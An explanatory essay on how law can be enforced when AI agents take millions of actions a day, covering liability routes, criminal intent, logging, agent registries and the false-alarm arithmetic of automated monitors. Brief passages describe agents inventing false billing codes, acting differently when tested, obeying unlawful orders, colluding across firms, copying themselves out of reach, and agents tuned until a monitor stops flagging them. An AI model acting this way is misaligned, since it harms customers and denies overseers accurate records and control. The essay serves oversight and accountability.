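# Enforcing the law when AI agents take millions of actions a day

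## Why do millions of AI agent actions strain case-by-case enforcement?

Enforcing the law means finding breaches, establishing who is responsible and imposing consequences. Police and prosecutors do this for crimes, regulators do it for most rules on business, and people who have suffered a loss can bring claims. Nearly all enforcement relies on individual adjudication, in which a court or agency decides each alleged violation separately, on its own evidence. This method suits human wrongdoers, who act at human speed and mostly break a given rule a few times before somebody objects.

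Case-by-case enforcement suits AI agents less well. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), in which four UK regulators work together, gives two examples. An agent asked to book a family holiday compares flights, accepts the airline's terms and pays. An agent in charge of an office inbox answers messages and forwards attachments, and may occasionally forward a confidential one to the wrong person. The four regulators agree that existing UK law covers agents.

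Here, an action is one step by an agent that has an effect outside it, such as sending a message, making a purchase or opening a file. A violation is an action, or a set of actions, that breaks a legal rule. Lawyers can dispute whether a hundred unlawful messages count as a hundred violations or one. The word "violation" is shorthand when the actor is a machine. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, points out that legal commands today always address human beings, if only through the companies and governments that humans run. An agent can do things that would be illegal for a person, but the case has to be brought against somebody else.

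### How much agents already do

Nobody has counted all agent actions, but some companies count their own. Salesforce (2026), which sells customer-management software, reported 3.2 billion "agentic work units" for the three months to 31 July 2026, almost double the previous quarter's total. That is about 35 million a day across all its customers. According to Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?*, a unit can be processing a prompt, completing a chain of reasoning or calling a software tool. Only calling a tool clearly resembles an action in the sense above, so the number of actions is probably lower.

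The count also depends on the definition. *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026) gives 7.2 billion units for the quarter to 31 October, about 78 million a day. It compares this with a "recalibrated" 4 billion for the previous quarter, which the company had first announced as 3.2 billion. If a company can raise its own total by 25% by recounting, a court that has to multiply a penalty by the number of violations should expect a dispute over that number.

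Agent use is also growing by other measures. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that, among active users of ChatGPT or Codex at organisations outside OpenAI, the share using Codex, OpenAI's agent, rose from just above zero in August 2025 to around 17% by June 2026. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counted the published connectors that let agents make payments, and found 46 in January 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that, according to the internet company Cloudflare, bots overtook humans online in June 2026, though "bots" includes a great deal of simple automated traffic as well as AI agents.

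The kind of action matters too, and the best evidence on this comes from a developer, meaning an organisation that builds the AI model or agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from the traffic of customers who build products on the company's models. Nearly half were for software engineering. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, typically emails to customers. These shares are reassuring, though Anthropic's own model, Claude, did the classifying. Even at 0.8%, however, a firm whose agents take 5 million actions a day would take 40,000 irreversible ones.

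### One case, from complaint to penalty

Suppose an insurance clerk charges a customer for a policy the customer had cancelled. Nothing happens until someone notices, usually the customer reading a bank statement. If the customer complains to a regulator, an investigator finds out which company took the money and, where it matters, which employee. A lawyer at the agency then chooses the rule that fits and drafts the charge.

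The next step is proof, which takes the most work. Every rule has elements, the separate facts that must all be true for there to be a violation. In this case, the elements are that there was a policy, that the customer cancelled it, and that the clerk charged the card afterwards. Many rules add an element about the wrongdoer's mental state, such as that the clerk acted on purpose, knew of the cancellation, or ignored an obvious risk. Rules without such an element impose what lawyers call strict liability. For example, a driver who goes over the speed limit has broken the law even if they honestly misread the speedometer. The distinction will be important for AI agents because their mental states, if they have any, are hard to fit into legal categories.

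How sure the tribunal must be depends on the type of case. In a criminal trial the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the US Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that this covers every fact that makes up the crime. Judges generally decline to express "beyond reasonable doubt" as a percentage. In most civil cases the claim need only be more likely true than not, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence and British lawyers call the balance of probabilities. US law also has an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, for some civil matters with more at stake.

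The clerk, or more likely the company, can then dispute the evidence at a hearing before someone neutral. If the tribunal finds a violation, it chooses a sanction. A criminal court can fine or imprison the offender, and a civil court can award damages to the customer. The usual sanction for breaking business rules is a civil penalty, which is money that a court or agency orders the wrongdoer to pay to the state, often as an amount per violation.

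Not all of these steps take more work as the number of acts grows. If the same company wrongly charges a thousand customers, the investigator needs to identify it only once, one lawyer can draft a charge that covers them all, and a court can impose a single sanction. But detection, proof and the hearing take human time roughly in proportion to the number of acts, unless the law allows some shortcut. Each customer has to notice their own loss, each cancellation has its own date and email, and the company may have a good answer for some customers and none for others.

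### The running example

A hypothetical deployer (an organisation or person that puts an agent to work) has agents that take 5 million actions a day. If one action in 10,000 is unlawful, that comes to 500 violations a day, or 182,500 a year.

Both figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Five million actions a day is a lot for one firm, though at the growth rates above it may not seem so for long. Salesforce's whole platform handled about 16 times as many a day last autumn, by the company's own generous way of counting. The error rate would be respectable in many offices. A clerk who took 200 actions a day at that rate would break a rule about once every 50 working days, and no regulator would hear of it.

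If the firm's violations went through the normal process and each case took ten hours of official time from complaint to decision, a year's violations would need 1,825,000 hours, which is the full-time work of about a thousand people for a single firm. At twenty minutes per case, the same load would need about 34 people. The volume alone therefore rules out ten-hour adjudication, but not adjudication altogether. Whether a twenty-minute decision can be fair is a much older question than AI.

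Detection looks worse. A reader who spent ten seconds on each action would need about 28 hours to get through 10,000 of them, and would find one violation on average. The regulator would need about 1,700 people working eight-hour shifts to read a single day's actions.

Errors also accumulate. Suppose a tribunal is right about 95 of every 100 violations it finds. In twenty findings it would make about one mistake, which an appeal might correct, but with 182,500 findings a year it would make more than 9,000.

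### Volume, common cause and record

The law has dealt with large numbers before, but the running example is only partly like a motorway full of speeding drivers.

Millions of agent actions are unusual in that a single organisation is behind them all, acting through copies of one piece of software. When thousands of drivers speed, by contrast, each is in a single car and can feel the threat of a fine. Hadfield (2024), a professor of law and economics, notes in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* that software can run in many places at once, and that an agent could "disappear" and then reconstitute itself, which makes it hard even to count the agents. Concentration helps a regulator who already knows the firm, but not one who has to start from an anonymous agent on a shopping site. Hadfield expects that tracing such an agent back to someone who can be sued will often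 be neither cheap nor easy.

Speed also makes violations harder to notice for the people who would normally report them. When an agent compares offers, accepts terms and pays almost at once, the DRCF warns, its own user may find it hard to follow what happened. Users also check less as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its programming agent, new users let the agent run without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still paying attention, but they were no longer looking at every action and could miss violations they would otherwise have reported.

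A sharper difference between agents and drivers is that agents' violations can share a cause. Drivers speed for different reasons, so a court learns nothing about one driver from proof that another was late for work. Copies of one model share the same faults. If the insurer's agent misreads cancellations that arrive after midnight, it will tend to misread them for every customer, and the year's 182,500 violations may result from a dozen defects. An investigator who understands one of those defects has learned something about thousands of cases. The developer can also act on what is learned. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes pausing access to a model after failures in internal use and building new tests from them.

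The same feature makes the harm less predictable. An average of 500 violations a day could mean 500 every day, or none for three months and then 45,000 in a weekend after a bad update. Agents that share a model may also not share a fault, because deployers give the model different instructions, tools and data, and its output varies from one run to the next. The DRCF adds a harder case, in which every agent looks harmless on its own and the harm arises only from their interaction, as when pricing agents settle into charging the same high price. Inspecting a single agent could then reveal no fault.

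Human conduct leaves only scraps of evidence, and much of a trial is spent reconstructing what happened from memory. Software can log each action as it takes it, and the DRCF paper says that rules enforced by the UK's data protection regulator already require traceable logs. Investigators can also rerun an agent a thousand times under nearly the same conditions to see how often the wrong charge goes through, which no court could do with a human clerk.

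How closely a rerun matches the original depends on whether the firm kept that version of the model and the instructions and data it had at the time. Even then, the outside world will have changed. A thousand reruns would show how often the agent makes such a charge, which is not quite the same as knowing why it charged this customer on that day.

A developer's logs show only part of what an agent does. Anthropic's researchers could sample almost a million individual actions, which nobody could do with a human workforce, but they had no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into one session. They also could not see whether a person later checked the result, or tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered went through or were only simulated. Privacy rules kept them from reading the underlying data by hand. The deployer would know some of these things, and the bank or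 shop the agent dealt with would know others. A complete record of an agent's conduct may well exist, then, but split among three or four parties, including the likely defendant.

### Most violations have always gone unpunished

Authorities don't have to catch all 182,500. Most drivers who go slightly over the limit never hear from them, and neither do most shops with a misleading sign or employers who miscalculate an hour of overtime. Police and regulators choose their cases partly by seriousness and partly by cost. Hadfield observes that rules for AI agents are enforced less often when they cost more to enforce, and the same is true of ordinary law. Enforcement works if enough people change their behavior because they expect consequences, and if those who suffer real harm can get a remedy.

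Society shouldn't tolerate violations by agents as readily as it tolerates small human ones, though. It can ignore the human ones partly because habit, conscience and fear of losing a job keep them small. A clerk whose manager orders a thousand wrongful charges may refuse or tell someone. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that AI agents will lack this restraint unless someone designs it in. They write mainly about government, where they think agents may be much more willing than human staff to follow unlawful orders. The gains from agents' violations can also go to a single firm. If a thousand drivers escape a ticket, each saves only a few minutes, but a firm that escapes enforcement over 182,500 wrongful charges keeps all the money.

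Regulators could also make the opposite error and enforce too strictly. Legislators wrote many rules expecting officials to overlook trivial breaches, but a regulator with complete logs could punish every one, which no legislature may have intended. The 500 daily violations in the running example also differ in seriousness. Perhaps 499 are late replies to customers and one is the release of a patient's medical file. A regulator who knew only the violation rate would not know which day the file was released.

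## Who answers in law for what an AI agent does?

A court can order a company to pay or to stop what it is doing, and can send one of its directors to prison. An AI agent has no money to take and cannot be imprisoned. The historian Yuval Noah Harari raised this objection after Argentina's President Milei proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations, according to Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026). Enforcement therefore needs a legal person to act against, meaning a human or an organisation that can own property and be a party to a lawsuit.

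A legal person need not be human, so a legislature could declare an AI agent to be one. Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, whose argument appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), thinks this would settle little. For two thousand years the law has treated some nonhuman things as persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but each has acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. If no human acts for an AI agent, giving it legal status would not provide one.

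When a firm runs an AI agent openly, it is easy to identify who is legally responsible. The UK's consumer protection regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), tells businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent. Firms that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, according to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026).

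When the regulator names the firm as the defendant, the 182,500 violations in the running example are all one defendant's conduct. The regulator can demand one set of records and ask for one order that stops every copy of the agent. The legal route determines how much the regulator must still prove act by act.

### Five routes to a defendant

The table applies the main routes to an insurer whose agent keeps charging customers after they cancel.

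| Route | Proved once | Proved for each act |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer's own duty | The rule binds this firm, and the agent was working for it | The agent charged this customer after the cancellation |
| Vicarious liability | The agent was doing the kind of work the firm gave it | The act would have been a legal wrong if an employee had done it |
| Negligence | The firm took too little care in choosing, testing or supervising the agent | The lack of care caused this customer's loss, and the size of the loss |
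| Product liability | The agent counts as a product, and its design was defective | The defect caused this person's injury or damage |
| Strict liability | The law makes this firm answerable however careful it was | The agent caused this harm |

Enforcing the deployer's own duty is usually the regulator's simplest route, because most business rules apply to the business whether a clerk or a program made the charge. Some duties concern the system itself. The CMA warns that a firm may break the law if it doesn't take appropriate steps to train its agent, or to check that its supplier has done so. If failing to make those checks is itself a breach, a regulator can prove the case without examining individual charges.

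Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) applies the same idea to AI, on the principle that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. The analogy is imperfect because the employer's liability derives from the employee's, and an AI agent has no liability of its own. This has caused tribunals little difficulty in simple cases. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

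Negligence suits large numbers of similar acts because a court can decide once whether the firm took reasonable care and apply that finding to all of them. But a firm that took reasonable care owes nothing. If reasonable testing could not have brought the error rate below one in 10,000, every one of the wrongly charged customers could lose a negligence claim. A firm would have less success arguing that the agent surprised it. Blycha and colleagues point out that courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, rather than the exact way it came about, and that deployers already have warning from published incidents that agents exceed their instructions.

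Product liability focuses on the developer. American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, which kept it outside product liability law. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) finds that courts increasingly analyse AI systems in terms of product design and foreseeable use, as in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case against a chatbot company. However, product liability is a poor fit for the insurer's case because it mostly covers injury and property damage, and a wrongful card charge is neither.

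Strict liability requires the least proof. Blycha and colleagues worry that it would deter firms from using agents unless they had practical ways to manage the risk and insure against it. The cost of small, frequent errors is predictable. At £40 a charge, the violations in the running example would cost £7.3 million a year. The cost of a rare error that empties a customer's account is harder to predict.

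### When nobody had a guilty mind

Most serious crimes require knowledge or intent, which none of these routes easily supplies. *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (Peterson and Nolette, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a struggling hospital that uses an agent to bill the US government, telling it to maximise receipts and avoid violating the law. After several months, the agent begins assigning false billing codes that inflate the payments. Health care fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but only for someone who acts "knowingly and willfully". The managers didn't know about the false codes. At worst they were careless, which is not enough for this crime.

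Prosecuting the hospital as a company runs into the same difficulty. Peterson and Nolette, who practise at a firm that defends companies against the government, cite a 2009 federal appeals ruling that corporate guilt depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. Gervais and Nay read the law more broadly and note that courts convict corporations by adding together what different employees knew. That approach still requires someone in the company to have known something relevant.

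A court could instead attribute intent to the agent. Peterson and Nolette object that its "intent" would be mostly opaque to investigators. That seems too pessimistic, because courts can't observe a human defendant's mind either and infer intent from conduct. If an agent picks the more expensive code in 900 of 1,000 reruns, a court has plenty of conduct to infer intent from. But reruns can't show that a person at the hospital wanted the result.

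The gap also narrows once someone at the firm learns what the agent is doing. Suppose the hospital's finance director reads a report about the false codes on 1 March and leaves the agent running. One email showing that the director had read the report could then prove knowledge for every later bill. At 500 bills a day, that is 15,000 bills in thirty days. Firms therefore have a reason not to check what their agents do, although US courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

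It is less clear whether knowing an error rate counts as knowing about the errors. Once the firm in the running example has measured its error rate, it can be practically certain that it will break the law tomorrow, but it can't say which customer will be harmed. American tort law, in a passage that Ayres and Balkin quote, treats people who are substantially certain of a consequence as if they had desired it. Courts have been wary of extending this rule to statistical knowledge. For example, selling cars is not considered murder, even though carmakers know that some people will die in them.

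### Objective standards instead of intent

Ayres and Balkin propose that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, which would avoid the search for a guilty mind. Where a human would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely, the people who design, maintain and use the program would instead have to meet a standard of reasonableness. Where the law already sets a higher standard, as it does for trustees and financial advisers, the firm would have to meet that standard when an AI does the work.

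In the hospital case, the court would ask whether a reasonable hospital would have let an agent told to maximise receipts choose billing codes unchecked. The court could answer that question once for all the bills.

Ayres and Balkin's justification starts from why the law examines people's actual thoughts. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that someone who made online threats had some understanding that the statements were threatening. Otherwise, people might censor their own lawful speech for fear of making a mistake. A program has no liberty to protect and no fear of prosecution, so Ayres and Balkin see no case for giving it the same protection.

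The program is never the defendant. Ayres and Balkin themselves insist that humans are the real parties in interest, and fear can keep people from using a lawful tool. Peterson and Nolette cite US decisions that generally forbid criminal sanctions such as imprisonment without some personal blameworthiness. Objective standards therefore seem persuasive for damages and civil penalties, but much less so for prison.

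They also blur the difference between carelessness and deliberate wrongdoing, which many statutes use to set the penalty. US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for "willful" infringement. Ayres and Balkin accept that a language model cannot infringe willfully, and would ask whether the humans involved acted reasonably. Treating unreasonable conduct as willful would make a careless firm pay the top rate on thousands of works, but not doing so would let firms escape that rate by leaving the copying to an agent without checking what it does.

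Gervais and Nay make the opposite objection, citing Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that AI has no mental states and so cannot have intentions. In their view, legal intent has never depended on what anyone actually thinks or feels. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm that the seller said he had agreed to as a joke, because his words and conduct had looked serious. Gervais and Nay would have courts weigh several factors to decide when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and then attribute that conduct to a human principal. The two proposals are closer than they may appear, since Ayres and Balkin would also ascribe intentions to programs where necessary.

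Legislatures could settle the matter by rewriting offences. Peterson and Nolette suggest lowering the required mental state to negligence for some crimes, or extending the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Under that doctrine, executives can be guilty of misdemeanours under federal food and drug law without proof of intent. In the meantime, they expect prosecutors to rely more on civil statutes, some of which double or triple the damages.

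### California's AB 316 and the dispute in Washington

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from using the defence that the system caused the plaintiff's harm autonomously. The rule is in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the legislature passed as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316). The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

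AB 316 is narrow. It creates no new claim, so a plaintiff must still prove negligence or some other wrong. Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability, and can present evidence that other parties were at fault, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. An insurer in California can no longer blame the agent, but it can still argue that no reasonable firm would have foreseen the defect. Because the law refers to harm to the plaintiff, it also fits a customer's lawsuit more obviously than a regulator's claim for penalties.

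The dispute in Washington is over whether lawsuits can control AI agents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build. He and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that legal experts have doubts. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, and it is unclear whether the developer or the business using the agent should be held responsible. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being liable under existing law.

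Bessent and Sacks are right about cases where an agent injures somebody and the developer was careless. Weil's warning applies where a statute requires intent and no human had it, or where everyone involved took reasonable care.

Two proposals in Congress would fill different parts of the gap. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they do too little to restrict their models' ability to hack, so a court would have to judge their precautions, though perhaps only once. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan goes further and would make developers liable for harm no matter how careful they had been, so a court could skip that question.

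On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models, in a case that may test existing law. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses OpenAI of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about safety.

### A consumer's own agent

UK regulators have concentrated on personal agents, which act for individual consumers. On 30 October 2026, the four members of the DRCF issued a joint statement on how existing legal frameworks apply to these agents and how the regulators will work together as their use grows. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) summarises the statement. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the members set out what they expect of firms that bring such products to market (DRCF, 2026). One member, the data protection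 regulator, had already expressed their shared view that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Neely, *AI agents*, 2026). It has also asked for evidence to help it write a statutory code on agents, so it evidently expects existing law to need explanation.

Personal agents are a difficult case because the consumer is the deployer. Suppose half a million people each have an agent that takes ten actions a day. Together the agents take as many actions a day as the firm in the running example (5 million) and commit as many violations (500), but each owner is responsible for only about one violation every 1,000 days. Pursuing the owners would be like ticketing speeding drivers who had all bought the same faulty speedometer. It makes more sense to pursue the supplier, who can fix the fault for everyone.

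Consumers also bear some legal responsibility for what their agents do. US statutes on electronic contracts let an agent make a binding purchase that no human reviewed, and Gervais and Nay explain that the decision to deploy the agent supplies the necessary intent. Responsibility for violations may depend largely on who decided how much the agent could do unsupervised. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* observes that some agents pause for approval before each action while others complete whole tasks unsupervised, and that the developer, the deployer or the user may make that choice.

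Suppliers might try to use their terms and conditions to settle who answers for an agent's actions. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) said that these terms should contain no surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong. Suppliers must also explain an agent's risks and let users control it easily. Meta had already changed its terms to make them fairer after talks with the regulator. The CMA advises users to check their agents' permissions regularly. A user who switched off every approval after a clear warning would presumably have a weaker complaint.

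### Several firms in one chain

A travel company's agent might run on a model that one firm developed, a second adapted and a third hosts, and it might deal with a bank's agent to make a payment. Ayres and Balkin compare such firms to the companies that together produce a finished product, each with a duty that depends on its role. Under the CMA's approach, the customer doesn't have to work out which firm is at fault, because the business that deals with the customer is responsible for the agent even if another firm supplied it. That business can then try to recover the money from its suppliers.

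Bringing a case against a supplier directly can cover more violations at once. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which Blycha and colleagues cite, a federal court in California let a claim proceed that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. A vendor may serve hundreds of employers, so a finding about its software could matter to all of their applicants. For the same reason, some proposals would make developers liable so that injured people can more easily sue together. But the cause of each violation is harder to prove against companies further up the supply chain, because every deployer adds its own instructions and data. If the developer was mostly to blame for one wrongful charge and the deployer for the next, a court may still have to decide them one at a time.

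Blycha and colleagues raise a worse possibility, that agents from different firms could cooperate towards a shared goal by unlawful means such as insider trading. Current technical protocols can establish that each agent existed and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent.

### Agents nobody can trace

Many AI agents already operate without disclosing whom they represent. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports that Arkose Labs found no verified disclosure of identity or principal in 97.7% of the AI agent sessions it classed as legitimate. In an earlier Arkose survey of 300 business leaders, only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. Arkose sells protection against bots, so it has a commercial interest in these findings, and an agent that doesn't disclose its owner may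 still have one. Most of these agents presumably have someone behind them, whom an investigator with legal powers could find through a payment account or a hosting company. Doing so 500 times a day would be much harder, which is why proposals to give agents identifiers or register them are attractive.

None of the five routes would work against an agent with no owner at all. According to Gervais and Nay, the laws of several US states already allow an AI system to operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. A regulator could sue such a company, but the company might have no money and no human officer to question. If the agent could also copy itself from machine to machine, as Blycha and colleagues fear, an order to shut down one copy would achieve little. Authorities could still freeze the accounts it used and order hosting companies to cut it off. The proposal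 by O'Keefe and colleagues to design agents to obey the law from the start matters most here, because a fine cannot deter an agent that has no owner to pay it.

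## How can violations be found among millions of actions?

Somebody has to find a violation before anyone can be held responsible for it. In the running example, agents take 500 unlawful actions a day and almost 5 million lawful ones, and a regulator would need about 1,700 people to read them all. Authorities therefore rely on people who report problems, on tests and spot checks, and increasingly on software that monitors other software.

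### Complaints, self-reports and whistleblowers

Complaints are a low-cost way for a regulator to find violations, and each one identifies a victim and usually a loss. But people complain only about what they notice. A customer may spot a £40 charge on a bank statement. A job applicant whom an agent unlawfully rejected sees only a rejection, and a patient whose medical file went to the wrong inbox may never hear of it. If one in twenty of the firm's violations led to a complaint, the regulator would receive 25 a day. Those would be enough to show that something is wrong at the firm, but most would concern harms that are easy to see.

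Firms sometimes report themselves, and in some fields they must. Under EU and UK data protection law, a firm has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a leak of personal data that puts people at risk. The 72 hours start when the firm becomes aware of the leak, so a firm that never checks its agents has nothing to report. A report can also prove that managers knew about a fault, which matters for crimes that require knowledge. Regulators usually offer lower penalties to firms that report themselves, but the offer is attractive only if the firm thinks someone might otherwise find out.

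Whistleblowers can reveal what a firm would rather hide. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Automation leaves fewer people who could come forward. If clerks had made the insurer's wrongful charges, dozens of them might have known, but an agent can make the same charges without any employee seeing one. One of the few engineers who maintain the agent could still hand over an internal report on a defect that explains thousands of charges.

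### Test purchases and spot checks

A regulator can also pose as a customer. To test the insurer's agent, it could take out a few dozen policies, cancel them at different times of day and see which cards the agent still charged. If the agent misreads every cancellation that arrives after midnight, a single test after midnight would expose the fault without the firm's cooperation.

Tests find only the faults that somebody thinks to test for. They can also miss faults if the system behaves differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars for years with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An agent could do something similar without anyone intending it, for example if test accounts have no purchase history and the agent treats new customers more carefully.

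Random audits of the firm's logs avoid both problems, because the auditor reads real actions and doesn't have to guess where the fault lies. But violations are rare, so a random sample of 1,000 actions would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 30,000 actions, which would take 83 hours at ten seconds each. An audit of that size would still probably miss the release of a single medical file. Random samples are better for estimating how common violations are than for finding each one.

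### What a usable log contains

A charge to a customer's card can look the same in a log whether or not it is lawful. The insurer's charge is a violation only because the customer had already cancelled, so an investigator also needs a record of the cancellation.

Stock market regulators have faced the same problem. An older data system that they still use contains only completed trades, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). It is therefore of little use for detecting spoofing, in which a trader places orders, cancels them before anyone accepts, and profits from the price movement they caused. For the same reason, logs of agents' actions should include attempts that the agent abandoned or that another system refused.

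For each action, a usable log would record the time, what the agent did, whether the action took effect, what information the agent was working from, which person or firm it was acting for, and any human approval. To rerun the agent, investigators also need the model version and its instructions. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that polices US brokers under the SEC's supervision. Its *GenAI* suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions and how to monitor which systems and data they use. Decisions are harder to log than actions because the reasons a model writes down are not always the ones that produced its output.

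The firm that keeps the log may also be the defendant, so it could be tempted to edit the log. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes logs that can be added to but not changed, with signatures from the hardware that ran the agent. Ruan's foundation promotes the system that would do this, but engineers have long used simpler versions. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so if anyone alters an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. An outsider has to hold a recent fingerprint, or the firm could rewrite the log and recalculate all the fingerprints.

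This protects entries after the firm has written them, but it doesn't prevent entries from being false or missing in the first place. An investigator could find some of the gaps by comparing the log with the bank's records, and a court may hold a gap against the firm that should have kept the record. Other gaps are harder to find, such as those left by agents that the firm doesn't know it has and so can't log. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff at most organisations now use agents without their employer's approval, often without the directors knowing.

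The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to build them to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and let the deployer monitor how the system is working. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

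The duties would leave large gaps in the running example even once they apply. An agent that only collects insurance premiums is probably not high-risk under the Act, but one that sets the price of health insurance is. Six months is also short, because a customer who noticed the charge a year later might complain within the time limit for a lawsuit and find that the firm had lawfully deleted the evidence.

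### Identifiers and registries

An online shop's log might show that an agent placed 300 fraudulent orders, but not whose agent it was. Number plates solve this problem for cars by connecting something a witness can see to a register of owners. Several proposals would do the same for agents.

The most detailed proposal, by Blycha and colleagues, would give each AI system an entry in an independent registry that ties it to at least one identified legal person. Software would check, at the time of each action, whether the agent had legal authority to take it. Revoking that authority would work as a kill switch. Businesses would have a reason to turn away unregistered agents, since a business dealing with one would have nobody to pursue if something went wrong. Governments could also require registration to take part in the economy. The design still needs practical testing, and Blycha and colleagues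 list participants who stay outside the framework as one of its limits.

Registration also works only if an agent can't use another agent's identity. An ID number alone is easy to copy, so the agent would have to prove its identity with a cryptographic signature, much as a bank card does. Even then, the registered owner might be a shell company with no money. A registry would probably help most when an honest firm has made a mistake and the delay comes from working out which firm to call.

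Investigators also need different identifiers to find the responsible firm and to find the faulty process. One registry entry could cover all of the insurer's agents, because the insurer answers for every copy. But to understand a wrongful charge, an investigator needs to know which copy made it, during which task and under which instructions. If a customer's own agent dealt with the insurer's agent and a bank then took the payment, all three records need a shared identifier. Otherwise, an investigator has to match them by time and amount, which becomes unreliable when thousands of similar payments go through every minute.

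### Why most alarms are false

Once there are logs, software can read all of them. Suppose the regulator runs a monitor that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of lawful actions. On an ordinary day with 5 million actions, 500 of them violations, it would catch 475 violations and wrongly flag about 5,000 lawful actions. Only 8.7% of the roughly 5,475 flags would be for actual violations.

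Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The monitor wrongly flags only a small share of lawful actions, but there are 10,000 times as many lawful actions as unlawful ones, so its false flags outnumber its correct ones. A regulator that fined the firm for every flag would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

The monitor still saves a lot of work. If a person needs five minutes to check a flag, 57 people could check a day's flags, while skimming every action would take 1,700. A second review stage reduces the work further. Suppose a different program that can see the customer's full file passes on 95% of the real flags and rejects 95% of the false ones. About 700 flags would remain, nearly two-thirds of them real, and seven people could check them.

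| Set-up | Real flags a day | False flags a day | Share of flags that are real | Violations missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 475 | 5,000 | 8.7% | 25 |
| One monitor with a tenth of the false flags | 475 | 500 | 49% | 25 |
| One monitor, but violations are ten times rarer | 48 | 5,000 | 0.9% | 2 or 3 |
| Second review that makes unrelated mistakes | 451 | 250 | 64% | 49 |
| Second review that shares half of the first monitor's false alarms | 451 | 2,625 | 15% | 49 |

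Reducing false flags helps far more than catching the last few violations. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would add only 25 real flags to a total of more than 5,000. The table also shows that if the firm improves its agents until violations are ten times rarer, more than 99% of the flags will be false. The people checking them may then stop paying attention.

The second review also throws out some real violations, which raises the number missed from 25 a day to 49, or almost 18,000 a year. The 64% figure holds only if the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If both programs use the same underlying model, they may misread the same ambiguous emails. In the last row of the table, the second stage repeats half of the first stage's false flags, and only 15% of the flags that reach a person are real.

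An average detection rate can also hide a type of violation that the monitor always misses. A monitor that catches 95% of all violations might catch every late reply to a customer and miss every leaked medical file. A firm may unintentionally make this worse by adjusting its agent until the monitor stops raising flags, since this may remove only the violations that the monitor can detect.

Investigators can examine related flags together, whereas the arithmetic counts each one separately. If a dozen defects cause most of the violations, each defect accounts for about 40 of the day's real flags. A reviewer who notices that several flags involve cancellations after midnight can search the log for every such cancellation. That search would also find cases the monitor missed.

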